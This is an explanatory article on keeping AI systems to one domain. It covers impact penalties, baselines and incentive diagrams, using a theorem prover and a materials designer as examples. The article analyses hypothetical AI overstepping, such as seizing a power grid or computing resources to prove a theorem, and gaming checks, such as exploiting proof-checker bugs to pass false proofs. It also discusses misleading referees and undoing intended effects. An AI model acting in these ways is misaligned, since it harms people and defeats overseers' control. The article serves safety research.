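# Keeping an AI System to One Domain When Its Effects Reach Beyond It

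## What it means to keep an AI to one domain

A domain-limited AI system is one that its builders intend for a single kind of work, such as proving theorems or designing materials. Most software, such as a chess program, has always been narrow in this way. Narrowness became a safety proposal once researchers began to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people across most kinds of thinking. Some of those researchers suggested that builders could get much of the benefit of such a system, at less risk, by limiting it to technical work and keeping it largely ignorant of people.

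Such a system still affects the world. Mathematicians read a theorem prover's results and change their plans. Engineers use a new material in their designs, and other engineers build on those designs. The computers that do the work draw power, give off heat and are usually connected to a network. A rule that keeps the work inside mathematics or chemistry doesn't cover these consequences. Anyone who wants a rule that does has to settle which consequences count and who decides. It is also unclear whether anyone can write such a rule without describing people, which the builders hoped to avoid.

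A *domain limit* is a rule meant to keep an AI system to one kind of work. That definition covers several quite different rules, and people can easily argue for one and then claim the benefits of another.

### A theorem prover and a materials designer

The theorem prover takes a mathematical statement and returns a proof in a language that a computer can check. Such systems now exist. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture with deep consequences for the distribution of the prime numbers. He had found the proof with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. It is written in Lean, a programming language for mathematics whose *kernel*, a small trusted program, accepts or rejects each proof. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, counts 175,187 files and about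 17 million lines. That is probably more Lean than people had ever written, according to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified the proof as correct after several independent checkers had accepted it. People are taking longer to understand the proof. Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page guide for human readers, and his version of 22 November reduces the theorem to thirteen hypotheses that the guide does not prove outright.

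The materials designer takes a request for a material with certain properties, such as an alloy that stays strong at 900 degrees and contains no cobalt, and returns a composition and a recipe for a laboratory to follow. It is a harder case than the prover, whose domain contains no physical objects and whose proofs a program can check from end to end. Because the designer's domain is matter, nobody benefits from its work until somebody makes the material, and no such program can certify that a powder is harmless to the people who will breathe it.

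### Why some researchers want systems that know little about people

The proposal grew out of writing on *task-directed AI*, much of it by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI. A task-directed AI carries out a series of orders from its users, each limited enough to complete with a bounded amount of effort. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls such a system a genie, in contrast to a sovereign, which pursues long-term goals in the world on its own. Yudkowsky points out in *Limited AGI* that limited tasks may need only limited powers, so a builder can leave some out. Safety then depends on the system never running a dangerous search, which is simpler to hope for than a dangerous search that happens to return a good answer.

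One way to restrict an AI's domain is to limit its ability to model minds. Arbital's *Behaviorist genie*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, describes an AI that does not model minds in more detail than some approved class of models allows. According to the entry, such an AI could still understand material objects and technology extremely well, and so could still achieve enough to change how the arrival of advanced AI turns out. The entry sketches two ways to build one. In the first, the system detects when a modelling problem is about to become a problem about minds and diverts it to the approved models. In the second, the system does not improve itself, and engineers know its algorithms completely and have never given it much ability to model people.

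A *human model* is any representation inside a system that predicts what people believe, want, approve of or do. A component that estimates whether a referee will accept a proof is a human model, and so is one that predicts which alloy will impress a customer, but a table of melting points is not.

Kumar and Garrabrant (2019), in *Thoughts on Human Models*, give several reasons for building AI systems without models of humans. A system with a good psychological model can work out which mistakes its overseers will make and which loopholes they will miss, so it is close to being a system that manipulates them. Ordinary programming errors also become more dangerous. If a programmer gets the sign of the objective wrong, a puzzle solver fails at puzzles, but a system built to satisfy human preferences works to frustrate them. An outsider could extort a system that accurately encodes human values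 by threatening the things people value. A sufficiently detailed model of a person might itself be able to suffer, a possibility that Bostrom calls mind crime. People can also trust their own inspection of a design more when the system that produced it does not know what pleases inspectors. Most of these reasons rest on the principle that the less a system's knowledge reveals about human preferences, the less its failures can depend on them. Kumar and Garrabrant state this principle in terms of mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another.

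They offer theorem proving and atomically precise manufacturing (building objects atom by atom) as examples of complex tasks that are independent of humans. They do not regard their case as decisive, and they list some difficulties themselves. But they think a builder should decide early whether to model humans, because human modelling is something to do very well or not at all.

Arbital calls the restriction very severe, since a system that cannot study minds cannot help work out what people value. The restriction also requires a reliable way to detect whenever the system starts to model a human, including when it models something that humans have partly affected, which covers much of the world. If engineers instead approve each new subject by hand, the system may open a new one every second. A commenter on the entry would find it shocking if people accepted so large a loss of usefulness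 for safety. The commenter also argues that if a system is safe only until it starts thinking about people, something is already deeply wrong with it, and the fault will probably show up some other way.

That second objection is a good one against anyone who thinks an AI's ignorance of people is enough to make it safe. It is weaker against using that ignorance as one precaution among several, and the entry says that most of the other safety problems would remain.

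### Four things a limit can restrict

A *knowledge limit* restricts what the system may represent. The behaviorist genie, for example, may not represent minds. Builders can impose such a limit through the system's design, through monitoring or through the choice of training material. Kumar and Garrabrant expect an AI that learns in a computer-generated world to contain far fewer models of humans than one that learns from human text and video. Under a strict knowledge limit, the prover would have definitions and theorems but no biographies of mathematicians, and the designer would have physics and chemistry but nothing on consumer taste.

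An *objective limit* restricts what the system's score depends on. Once we pick the facts that belong to the domain, the objective stays within the domain if any two histories of the world that agree on those facts receive the same score. A prover that scores 1 for a valid proof and 0 otherwise meets this condition, because changes in the weather or in anybody's wages don't affect its score. The designer's score depends only on a calculation if it is the strength that a fixed simulation computes for a given recipe. But if the score is the strength that a laboratory instrument reports, it depends on the instrument, the technician and the building's electricity supply, so the objective extends well beyond metallurgy.

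An *output limit* restricts what the system may release through its intended channels. It defines a set of permitted outputs, and a gate, either a program or a person, checks whether each output is in that set. The gate checks only the output itself, not its later effects. For the prover, the gate might pass only files that the Lean kernel accepts. For the designer, it might pass only a formula and a recipe in a fixed format, using elements from an approved list.

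An *effect limit* restricts what may change in the world. It depends on the idea of a *downstream effect*, which is a change outside the system caused by the system's output or operation. These effects can occur far from the system's domain. The files for the Riemann proof contain only number theory, but they caused money to change hands between strangers on betting markets. In the days after the proof, the markets' estimated chance that somebody would resolve another famous problem, P versus NP, before 2028 rose from 5% to over 50%, according to a post in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

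A *baseline* is the imagined course of events with which one compares the actual course. An effect is a difference from the baseline, so what counts as an effect depends on which baseline one chooses. If the baseline is a world in which nobody ever switched the prover on, its effects include its whole electricity bill and everything that follows from its proofs. If the baseline is a world in which the prover ran as usual but printed nothing, the electricity no longer counts. If it is a world in which a human mathematician found the same proof ten years later, most of the remaining effect is having the proof ten years earlier.

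An effect limit allows the world to differ from the baseline only in stated respects or by a stated amount. Engineers can impose one with an *impact penalty*, a term they subtract from the system's objective in proportion to how far the world departs from the baseline. Yudkowsky treats this as partly a way of limiting a system and partly a way of giving it good goals, since a system with a successful penalty would not aim to carry out large plans. He puts "taskishness" in the same class. A taskish AI tries to do only a bounded amount, at every level of its internal organisation.

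### None of the four guarantees another

Four imaginary theorem provers are enough to show that the limits are independent. Each of them obeys one limit and breaks the rest.

Limiting an AI's knowledge to one domain does not by itself limit its objective, outputs or effects. Engineers could remove every model of humans from a theorem prover, so that it represents only mathematics, physics and computer hardware, but then carelessly score it by the number of processors it keeps busy and let it send any command to any network. Its objective would no longer be about theorems, its outputs would have no limit, and its effects would include putting other people's computers out of service. Its ignorance of people would be little protection. According to Grace's (2014) summary of the book *Superintelligence* in *Superintelligence 8*, Bostrom names six abilities that would matter most to an AI trying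 to take control. Only one of them is social manipulation. Two others are hacking and technology research, and a system could get a long way in either with very little knowledge of psychology.

The Riemann hypothesis catastrophe is the famous example of a limited objective with unlimited effects. Somebody asks an AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into computing hardware, killing everyone in the process. LessWrong's *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe* tentatively traces the idea to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) credits Minsky with a version in which the AI converts only the Earth. *Superintelligence 12* (Grace, 2014) explains that Bostrom uses the story as an example of "infrastructure profusion", in which an AI pursuing some goal diverts most resources into infrastructure at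 humanity's expense.

A system with a purely mathematical objective can harm people without malice. Suppose it scores 1 if it produces a valid proof and 0 if it does not, and let p(c) be its best chance of success with an amount c of computing power. The system can leave extra computers idle, so p(c) never falls as c grows. If it picks whichever plan has the highest expected score, and taking over a power grid would raise p from 0.9990 to 0.9991, it will take over the grid. The score does not count the harm to people who depended on the grid, because an objective limited to mathematics cannot count anything outside mathematics as a loss. An impact penalty could count that harm, but only by making the objective depend on the rest of the world, so the objective would no longer be limited to mathematics.

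Asking a prover for only one proof helps less than it seems to, because the prover could still spend any amount of hardware on rechecking the finished proof. Grace gives the parallel case of an agent whose only goal is to make ten paperclips. Once it has apparently made them, it can still gain by becoming more certain that there are ten. More generally, Turner proves that, under conditions he describes as reasonably broad, most objectives are best served by gaining power and resources.

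The psychologist Steven Pinker disagrees in a passage that Grace quotes. He argues that intelligence is skill at finding means to a goal, that the goals come from elsewhere, and that being smart is not the same as wanting something. Even if he is right, the calculation still holds, because the only goal in it is a proof. A more promising objection is to the assumption that the system searches every possible plan, including physical ones, for the highest score. Grace mentions that short time horizons and goals that take few resources to fulfil would make large investments in infrastructure less attractive, and an engineer might be able to build in these features.

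AI systems have now worked on the Riemann hypothesis, the problem in the story. In the summer of 2026 an Anthropic employee told Claude to make a serious attempt to prove it. Claude failed, but it improved a related result. Mathematicians had shown that at least 41.6% of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function lie where the hypothesis puts all of them, and Claude raised the figure to 67.2%. The full proof followed in November, and it shows that an AI system could help settle the hypothesis without a planet's worth of hardware, so the story exaggerates how much this theorem requires. The proof does not test the story's reasoning about goals, because that reasoning is about an agent that pursues one fixed goal with free use of the physical world. Alpöge instead obtained the proof by patiently prompting an unreleased model, as Häggström (2026) describes in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*.

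A strict gate can limit a prover's output to Lean files, but the prover behind it is still a general language model, trained on an enormous quantity of human writing and rewarded for satisfying customers. Neither its knowledge nor its objective is confined to mathematics. Its effects can also reach beyond mathematics, because Lean source files can carry code that runs on the computer of whoever compiles them. When the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the Riemann proof, they ran their proof checkers on an inert export of it, out of reach of any malicious code in the sources. They took this precaution even though they described such code as hypothetical.

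A proof checker can also fail as a gate by accepting a false proof. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) recounts that, as AI systems began to write more and longer Lean proofs, some people wondered whether an agent might exploit a bug in the kernel instead of writing the real proof. Breitner calls the worry theoretical and has not seen an agent try this without being told to. Still, 2026 brought a short spike in newly discovered bugs in Lean's kernel and other checkers. His own checker, con-leche, comes with a formal proof, relative to set theory, that it cannot accept a false proof. That closes most of the gap between the files a checker accepts and valid proofs, but it does not affect what a valid proof does once people have it.

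Finally, an effect limit can be met trivially. A sealed machine might run a prover that has detailed models of its operators, an objective of making them happy and permission to write anything to its disk. If staff destroy the disk unread every night, the machine's only effects on the world are the electricity it uses and the heat it gives off, even though nothing limits the system's knowledge, objective or outputs. The machine is also useless, because anyone who runs a prover wants at least one downstream effect, which is that somebody learns whether the theorem is true.

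The limits are logically independent, but in practice they support one another. A system without models of its operators will be less able to manipulate them, and restricting its outputs gives it fewer opportunities to try.

### Where narrow skill comes from

All four definitions assume that a builder can give a system one skill and withhold another. Yudkowsky warns that this is harder than it looks, because skill in a particular domain can often be derived from a more general architecture. In his example, an AGI would not have separate handcrafted modules for thinking about cars and planes that could be built to different levels of ability. Similarly, if the prover is good at theorems because it is good at abstraction, search and programming, it already has much of what it would need for chemistry or for breaking into computers.

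One skill can also produce another. Grace's notes in *Superintelligence 8* describe an AI that is good at AI research and could use that skill to give itself the social skills it lacks. A limit on a system's knowledge may therefore hold when engineers install the system but fail later. Yudkowsky adds that more material and cognitive power is useful for almost any goal, so a limited system will keep having reasons to outgrow its limits, and its builders would have to remove those reasons in many different places.

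The Riemann proof supports him on the first point. Alpöge used Claude, a general-purpose model that talks with people in ordinary language, rather than a system that knew little beyond number theory. By his own account, which Mowshowitz reproduces, he steered Claude towards a promising combination of ideas, and Claude far outpaced him near the end. Mowshowitz also quotes Yudkowsky's prediction that the methods behind the proof should generalise to anything with a definite test of success, including making better AI. The proof alone does not establish that. But the strongest theorem proving of 2026 came from a system with no meaningful limit on its knowledge, which is roughly what the commenter on the behaviorist genie expected builders to choose. Claude was a theorem prover in November mostly because somebody asked it for a theorem. A materials-design system built on the same kind of model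 would already know a good deal about its customers.

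## Why a boundary cannot count every effect

The knowledge in the strongest theorem provers extends far beyond mathematics, so a builder who still wants a boundary may try to limit the system's effects instead. But no machine can obey the obvious rule, that a theorem prover must change nothing outside mathematics. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2015) calls this the fundamental challenge in defining a small effect.

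Whatever a machine does or fails to do has some physical effect on the whole future. A running prover warms the air around it, which eventually alters the weather, and the weather alters when people travel and whom they meet. Naiff and Goel (2023) point out in *Low-impact agency* that lifting a finger could, through the weather, delay a conception by seconds, so that a genetically different child is born. Leaving the prover idle also has effects, because the air ends up in a different arrangement than if the prover had run. A ban on every effect outside the domain would therefore forbid both running the prover and leaving it off.

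Banning only large effects is not enough either. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. The voter eats apricots instead of biscuits and, partly for that reason, votes for Alice instead of Bob. Alice wins, which is a large effect, but they don't think the breakfast should count as high impact, because many minor things could have swung an election that close. They decide to count only the changes that somebody could have predicted from knowing that the AI was on.

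### A goal minus a penalty

Armstrong and Levinstein argue that a list of harms for an AI system to avoid has to grow with the system's power. It starts with not killing anyone and soon has to mention imprisonment, happiness and free will. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) reach a similar conclusion formally. They show that, under certain conditions, designers would have to supply a prohibitive amount of information before a very capable system could safely pursue a goal defined by outcomes. A general penalty for changing things might spare designers from having to specify so much.

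The objective that Armstrong and Levinstein propose is

U = u − μR

where u scores the task, R measures impact, and μ sets how much impact matters relative to the task.

The task score u must have an upper bound. If u counted theorems, a plan to seize every computer on Earth and prove a trillion theorems could score high enough to outweigh almost any penalty. If u runs from 0 to 1, no plan can gain more than 1, and any plan for which μR is above 1 scores worse than doing nothing. Armstrong and Levinstein also want a score close to the maximum to be fairly easy to reach, so that a bigger plan can add little. The imaginary prover that took over a power grid gained only 0.0001 in expected score, so a very small penalty would have stopped it.

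Their baseline for R is the world in which nobody ever succeeds in switching the system on. To give that world a definite probability, they run the start signal through a wire that crosses an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. The system compares the future given that the signal arrives (X) with the future given that it doesn't (¬X). The builders can make X almost certain, because a probability *given* ¬X doesn't depend on how likely ¬X was.

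Staff who saw the signal fail would probably try again, so the world that is supposed to lack the system would soon contain it. The paper acknowledges this problem and leaves the details to other work. It also suggests sealing the system in a box so that nobody outside can tell whether it is on. Otherwise, the news that it was running would count as an effect.

### The variables decide the verdict

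The next step is to sort all possible worlds into cells. Two worlds belong to the same cell if they agree on every variable in a long list, and no other difference between them counts. Armstrong and Levinstein's examples of variables are the air pressure in Dhaka, the average brightness of the night at the South Pole, the rotational speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. They think a list for a superintelligent system would need millions or even billions of variables, so that the system could not gain much power without disturbing some of them. The disturbance has to occur early, because a system that already controlled the world could set the variables to any values it liked.

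For each cell, the system estimates how likely the world is to end up there with the system on and with it off. R is the largest difference between the two:

R = max |P(cell | X) − P(cell | ¬X)|

Builders have to leave out any variable that directly reveals whether the system is on, such as the prover's own electricity use. The whole country's electricity use would not reveal this if the prover's share is too small to distinguish from normal variation.

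The breakfast example now gives the right result. Before the meal, the AI cannot tell whether apricots favour Alice or Bob, so Alice's chance of winning is the same given X as given ¬X. If the AI could predict the voter and chose the apricots for that reason, the two chances would differ and R would rise.

An example with made-up numbers, which doesn't describe any real weakness in cryptography, shows how much depends on the list of variables. A prover can publish a proof, for which u is 1, or stay silent, for which u and R are both 0. Let μ be 20. The list has two variables, which record whether the air pressure in Dhaka and the brightness at the South Pole are above average a year later. These give four possible combinations, or cells, each with a probability of about 0.25. Publishing shifts these probabilities by at most 0.0001, so R is 0.0001. Publishing therefore scores 1 − 20 × 0.0001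 = 0.998, compared with 0 for staying silent, so the prover publishes.

Now suppose the proof contains a fast method for breaking a common kind of encryption, and add a third variable for whether most private communications are still secure a year later. The chance that they are secure is 0.98 if the prover stays off and 0.58 if it publishes. There are now eight cells, and in each of the four "secure" ones the probability falls from about 0.245 to about 0.145, so R is about 0.1 and publishing scores 1 − 2 = −1. The prover now stays silent because the list of variables has changed, although the proof and its consequences are the same.

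The formula has another weakness, which appears only with longer lists. If the builders add ten variables unrelated to the proof, each equally likely to go either way, the same shift of 0.4 in the security of communications spreads over 4,096 "secure" cells. The largest difference in any one cell is then about 0.0001, so the prover publishes again. The long list that Armstrong and Levinstein want for safety would thus hide the effect it was meant to catch. They say that "softer" versions of the formula could work. One candidate is half the sum of the differences over all cells, which stays at 0.4 however many unaffected variables the builders add.

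A list of purely physical quantities can also rank harms absurdly. Naiff and Goel repeat Armstrong's example of an AI that finds its actions have pushed the Earth slightly off balance, which will noticeably change the planets' orbits within a billion years. Measured by displaced mass, killing everyone would be trivial by comparison. The materials designer faces a more ordinary version of this problem. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) describes an AI that runs a chemical plant under a penalty on the mass of waste it releases. The AI would choose a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a lot of harmless waste. No value of μ fixes this, because a high value closes the plant and a low value leaves the toxic reaction in place.

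### Importance and detectability

Armstrong and Levinstein offer two other tests that don't sort worlds into cells. One measures whether it matters that the system was on (X) rather than not (¬X). It uses a large set of utility functions, each of which scores whole futures in its own way, and a large set of other facts about the world. R is the largest change in any function's expected score when X replaces ¬X, whichever of the other facts is already known. If the system's impact is low, learning that it was on should be no more informative than learning some other fact. For the invented proof, the expected score of a function that counts only penguins would hardly change, while that of a function that counts private letters read by strangers would change a great deal. The result therefore depends on which functions are in the set, instead of which variables are on the list.

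The other test is whether anyone could later detect that the system had been switched on. For example, a nineteenth-century Londoner who left no trace probably had very little impact. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an ideal reasoner who looks at the world perhaps fifty years after the switch-on. A reasoner with all the data might always detect the system, so Armstrong and Levinstein supply the data in random portions and record what share the reasoner needs before the odds reach ten to one either way. As printed, this share rises as impact falls, so a penalty would have to use something like one minus the share. A famous proof would count as high impact on this test even if it is harmless, because mathematicians will still be citing it in fifty years.

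Both tests, like the cells, count only effects that somebody can foresee. Arbital's entry *Low impact* objects that this confuses the world with our knowledge of it, and asks whether an AI may release poison as long as it doesn't know who will be hurt. But the total number of poisonings is predictable even when the victims aren't, so a variable for that total would register the release if somebody had thought to include it.

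As a system learns more physics, it foresees more of the consequences of its ordinary actions, until every action carries the maximum penalty. If doing nothing escapes the penalty, the system does nothing at all, as Lindner and colleagues argue. If doing nothing carries the maximum penalty too, the penalty no longer affects the system's choices. According to the entry, a system could behave well throughout training and reach this point only afterwards.

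### Whether the measure can do without people

Much of the appeal of a general penalty is that nobody has to tell the system what people value. Armstrong and Levinstein partly achieve this with their variables. They define the Shanghai figures as a signal along a particular wire, so the system doesn't need the concept of a stock exchange. But for the utility functions, they suggest letting the AI, or another superintelligence, select a set that probably includes whatever humans may really care about, then adding others as a precaution. A system that can make that selection has a very good model of humans, which the behaviorist genie was supposed to lack.

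A large and varied list of effects might be enough to measure impact, even if nobody knows which items matter. Naiff and Goel note that we would call the moon's disappearance a high impact even if nobody cared about the moon for its own sake, because so many other things would change. They also expect people to agree more about impact than about values. In their example, Gandhi and Hitler would both have called the invasion of Poland impactful.

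This is persuasive for big, crude disasters, because a prover that took over the power grid would change something on almost any long list. It is much less persuasive for the invented proof, which could make private messages readable without visibly changing the air pressure in Dhaka. To catch that effect, somebody has to think of including communications, and they will do so because people care about privacy.

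Choosing at random doesn't solve this. In the discussion *Best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures*, Victoria Krakovna, who has designed impact measures, expects that a penalty based on random utility functions would mostly reward particular arrangements of air molecules. A system that couldn't perceive air molecules would avoid this problem, but it might miss poisonous gas in a room. She doubts that any impact measure can be useful without drawing on human values, but she thinks it can draw on them as long as it is easier to build than a full account of what people value.

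Such a penalty is also hard to combine with a limit on human models. To compute R, the prover must predict the value of each variable both when the prover is on and when it is off. It can define the Shanghai figures as a signal on a wire, but it can't predict them without some model of what traders do when they hear about a proof. The security of communications likewise depends on who reads the proof and what software they write. A crude statistical model of readers might be enough, and a builder might approve one, but it would still be a human model. Without it, the prover could estimate its impact only on things that people don't affect.

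By 2021 Armstrong had come to think that human values define what counts as a "large" or "dangerous" impact, as he wrote in *General alignment plus human values, or alignment via human values?*. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, replied that this is true but weak, since any realistic safe AI will contain some information about human values and the language model GPT-3 already contained plenty. His reply is a fair defense of impact measures in general, but it doesn't help a builder who planned to keep such information out.

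### Letting the useful effect through

In a remark quoted in the pessimism discussion, Shah doubts that a measure can be independent of human values, prevent every catastrophe and still leave the system useful. He wrote in 2019 that people working on impact measures usually say little about usefulness. Armstrong and Levinstein do discuss it at some length. They observe that the mere fact that an AI had done something might be reported and might influence economic policy, philosophy and AI development. Publishing a proof changes the world in ways a good predictor can foresee, and the people who run the prover want some of those changes.

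If a system's impact is measured against a world where it was never switched on, the system can finish its task and then improve its score by cancelling the consequences, which researchers call offsetting. The *Low impact* entry gives the example of an AI that cures cancer and then kills enough people to return the death rate to what it would have been without the cure. Similarly, a prover might publish its theorem, collect its score and then try to discredit the proof.

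Other baselines have other faults:

- If the baseline is the state of the world when the system started, the system gains by stopping anything from changing, including changes that other people make. DeepMind researchers report interference of this kind in a small simulated environment in *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects*.
- A *stepwise* baseline compares each action with doing nothing from that moment on, so past effects no longer count and the system has no reason to undo them. It also has no reason to undo the bad ones. In an example that Lindner and colleagues discuss, a robot opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind will break a vase unless the robot shuts the door behind it. The robot pays the penalty for the vase when it opens the door and gains nothing by closing it.
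- Both baselines that rely on inaction assume that inaction is safe, which is false for a system that is driving a car.

Other systems cause a further problem for any baseline of inaction. If two provers back each other up, each one's baseline already contains the theorem, because the other would have proved it. Each then has almost no impact by its own measure, however large their combined effect. Armstrong and Levinstein propose making each system indifferent to the other's existence, which they admit is a patch.

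The simplest way to get useful work out of the system is to start with μ so high that the system does nothing, then lower μ until it acts. But nobody knows how wide the safe range is, or whether there is one. An operator might lower μ a million times without result, and then one more step might take the system straight from doing nothing to acting dangerously.

Armstrong and Levinstein's alternative is to exempt the desired effect, which in one version is the system's message. A second device would print a random message if the system stayed off, so every message has some chance of appearing either way, and R compares only worlds in which the same message appeared. For the prover, R compares a world in which it published the proof with one in which random typing happened to produce the same proof. In the invented example, communications are equally insecure in both worlds, so R drops back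 to almost nothing and the prover publishes. The exemption stops the prover from acting by any other route, but it removes the penalty on everything that follows from the proof. Armstrong and Levinstein say explicitly that it does not make the message safe.

A narrower version exempts an announcement of success but still applies the penalty to the message itself. Armstrong and Levinstein's example is an AI that picks one stock out of a thousand, where a random pick would have had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being the best performer. The AI only raises the chance of something that could have happened by luck. This suits the materials designer fairly well. Suppose that a laboratory will test one of a thousand candidate alloys, that ten of them would pass, and that one of those ten is poisonous. A random pick that passed would have a one-in-ten chance of being poisonous. A designer that always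 chose the poisonous alloy would raise that chance to certainty, and R would register the difference if poisoning is on the list. The method does little for the prover, because they want success without the AI to be reasonably likely, and random typing practically never proves a hard theorem.

Another proposal splits a task between two AI systems. To aim a laser at an approaching asteroid, one AI supplies the horizontal coordinate and the other supplies the vertical one. Each is designed to evaluate its output only in worlds where the other is off. The laser misses in those worlds, so each AI can give its correct coordinate and still count as low impact. The scheme fails if either AI can observe that the other is on.

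The *Low impact* entry considers exempting everything that follows from completing the task from the penalty, but finds this too generous. If the task is to paint all cars pink, the rule would allow paint made of tiny machines that keep copying themselves. Penalizing the copying while exempting effects such as people noticing their pink cars seems to require judging which consequences are acceptable. The entry falls back on a short list of permitted effects, such as cured patients feeling better, and penalizes every other effect. A different approach removes the system's incentive to cause effects instead of counting them.

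### Impact penalties in 2025 and 2026

Instead of tracking billions of variables, researchers went on to build narrower measures. The best known is attainable utility preservation, which Turner and two colleagues published in 2020. The designer picks several auxiliary goals, and the penalty adds up how much an action changes the agent's ability to achieve each of them, compared with doing nothing. This discourages an agent from gaining power as well as from breaking things. It is weak as a domain boundary because, as *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) puts it, the futures it protects are the agent's own options. The invented proof could ruin other people's privacy without changing the prover's own abilities. Naiff and Goel add that an agent could get round the limit on its power by building a second agent, whose abilities the measure doesn't count.

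*AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) argues that such measures work only in fairly simple environments, such as grid worlds, because the agent must be able to observe the state of its surroundings. Some newer work applies to more complex environments by changing what the penalty measures. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) replace the auxiliary goals with scores from a panel of overseers, which can be smaller language models. An action's penalty is the total difference between the panel's scores for that action and its scores for a safe default. Instead of relying on a guess for the penalty's weight, μ, their method raises it after a harmful outcome and lowers it after a harmless one. They prove that the long-run rate of harm settles at or below a target the user chooses. In tests with language-model agents, the rates came close to the targets.

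The method makes real progress on the tuning problem, but it has to observe harm to learn from it. Overman and Bayati say that it needs a default action known to be safe and is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes. A cipher breaks only once, so raising the penalty afterward would be too late to prevent the harm.

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, ranks low impact fourth of five goals, below deferring to humans, keeping the off switch working and telling the truth, and above the task. His proofs require the auxiliary functions to be varied but don't depend on any particular choice of them, which lends some support to using a long, unselective list. The proofs show that the agent stays correctable and avoids irreversible moves within his model, but not that a varied list would pick out the effects people mind.

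Other recent papers keep the form of Armstrong and Levinstein's objective but give up its generality. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) subtracts a rate of harm, relative to a reference action, from the desired outcome. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) penalises language-model agents for doing favours that harm an absent team. In cases designed as traps, the penalty cut the share of favours that did harm from 43.9% to 24.1%, but also cut the share of requests the agents granted from 77.5% to 70.5%. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), which concerns insuring the actions of AI agents, counts a side effect only if the agent can't cheaply reverse it and it changes something designated in a contract, such as a ledger, a database or a legal commitment. This rule excludes a broken cipher or a poisonous alloy unless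 the contract designates it.

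## Sealed systems and the channels that leak

An impact penalty penalizes a system for changing the world but leaves in place whatever incentives it had to make the change. A builder could try to remove those incentives instead. If nothing outside mathematics can raise a theorem prover's score, the prover has no incentive to interfere with the power grid, and nobody needs a list of millions of variables to protect the grid from it. To check that nothing outside mathematics can raise the score, the builder has to trace every way an action could affect it.

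### Tracing an action to its reward

A *causal influence diagram* is a graph that shows which variables affect which, with an agent's decisions and goals marked. Decision nodes stand for the agent's choices, utility nodes for the scores it tries to maximise, and the other nodes for anything else of interest, such as the weather or a reader's opinion. An arrow means one variable directly affects another, and an arrow into a decision means the agent knows that variable's value when it chooses. The arrows never form a loop, and none leaves a utility node.

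Researchers still use these diagrams. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses them to formalise the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows. In *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting* (2025), a language-model agent builds a diagram of its own situation, acts on it and revises it as it learns more.

An agent has a *control incentive* over a variable X if changing X would help it score higher. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, make this exact. They take an agent that already follows the best available policy, and they imagine that X alone responds as if the agent had taken some other action, d, while everything else responds to what the agent really did. The agent has a control incentive over X if, under every best policy,

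E[U(X_d)] ≠ E[U]

where U is the score, X_d is the value X would have had under d, and U(X_d) is the score that results. Both averages take into account what the agent knows when it decides.

Suppose a prover's only decision is which file to submit. It scores 1 if the Lean kernel accepts the file and 0 if the kernel rejects it. Mathematicians also read the file and change their plans. The best policy is to submit a valid proof, which scores 1. If we hold the kernel's verdict at what it would have been for an empty file, the score drops to 0, so the prover has a control incentive over the verdict. If we hold the mathematicians' plans at what they would have been after an empty file, the score is still 1, so the prover has no control incentive over their plans, even though it changes them.

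The second result doesn't require the numbers. Everitt and colleagues prove that a control incentive over X is possible only if a directed path (a chain of arrows that all point forward) runs from the decision through X to a utility node. In the prover's diagram, an arrow runs from the file to the mathematicians' plans, but none runs from their plans to the score, so the prover has no control incentive over those plans. When a path does exist, some choice of numbers for the diagram would produce an incentive, but the real numbers might not.

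*The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of this work, explains why the path must start at the decision. Under older definitions, an agent had an incentive to control a variable whenever it would benefit from doing so. A chess program would therefore always have an incentive to make its opponent resign at once, even if it had no way to do so.

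### Small changes that open a path

The result for the prover depends on details that its builders could easily change without noticing.

- If a human referee scores the proof, a path runs from the file through the referee's beliefs to the score. The prover may now have an incentive to mislead the referee.
- If the prover can send commands over a network, a path runs from the commands through the power grid to the available computing power, and from there to the chance of finding a proof. This is the Riemann hypothesis catastrophe drawn as a diagram.
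- If the score adds up theorems over many years, a path runs from today's theorem through the mathematicians' opinion of the prover to its budget, its hardware and its later theorems. The prover may now have an incentive to cultivate its reputation, although its score still counts nothing but valid proofs.

The last case is the least obvious. An objective limit, which restricts the facts that the score depends on, doesn't rule it out, because the system can use people to get more theorems even if the score doesn't include facts about people. The problem is worse for the materials designer if its score is an instrument reading, because the recipe affects the reading through the technician who makes the sample.

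A builder can protect a variable by cutting the path from the system's actions to its score on either side of that variable. Everitt and colleagues give an example of cutting between the variable and the score. A system that recommends posts and earns reward for clicks may have an incentive to change its users' opinions, since users with stronger emotions may click more predictably. The builders could instead reward it for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the users' original tastes. The system then gains nothing by changing anyone's opinions, as long as the prediction excludes the effect of posts the users have read since. Path-specific objectives develop this idea further by crediting an action only for effects that travel along chosen paths. The alternative is to cut between the actions and the variable, so that the actions can't affect the variable at all, or can't affect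 it in time.

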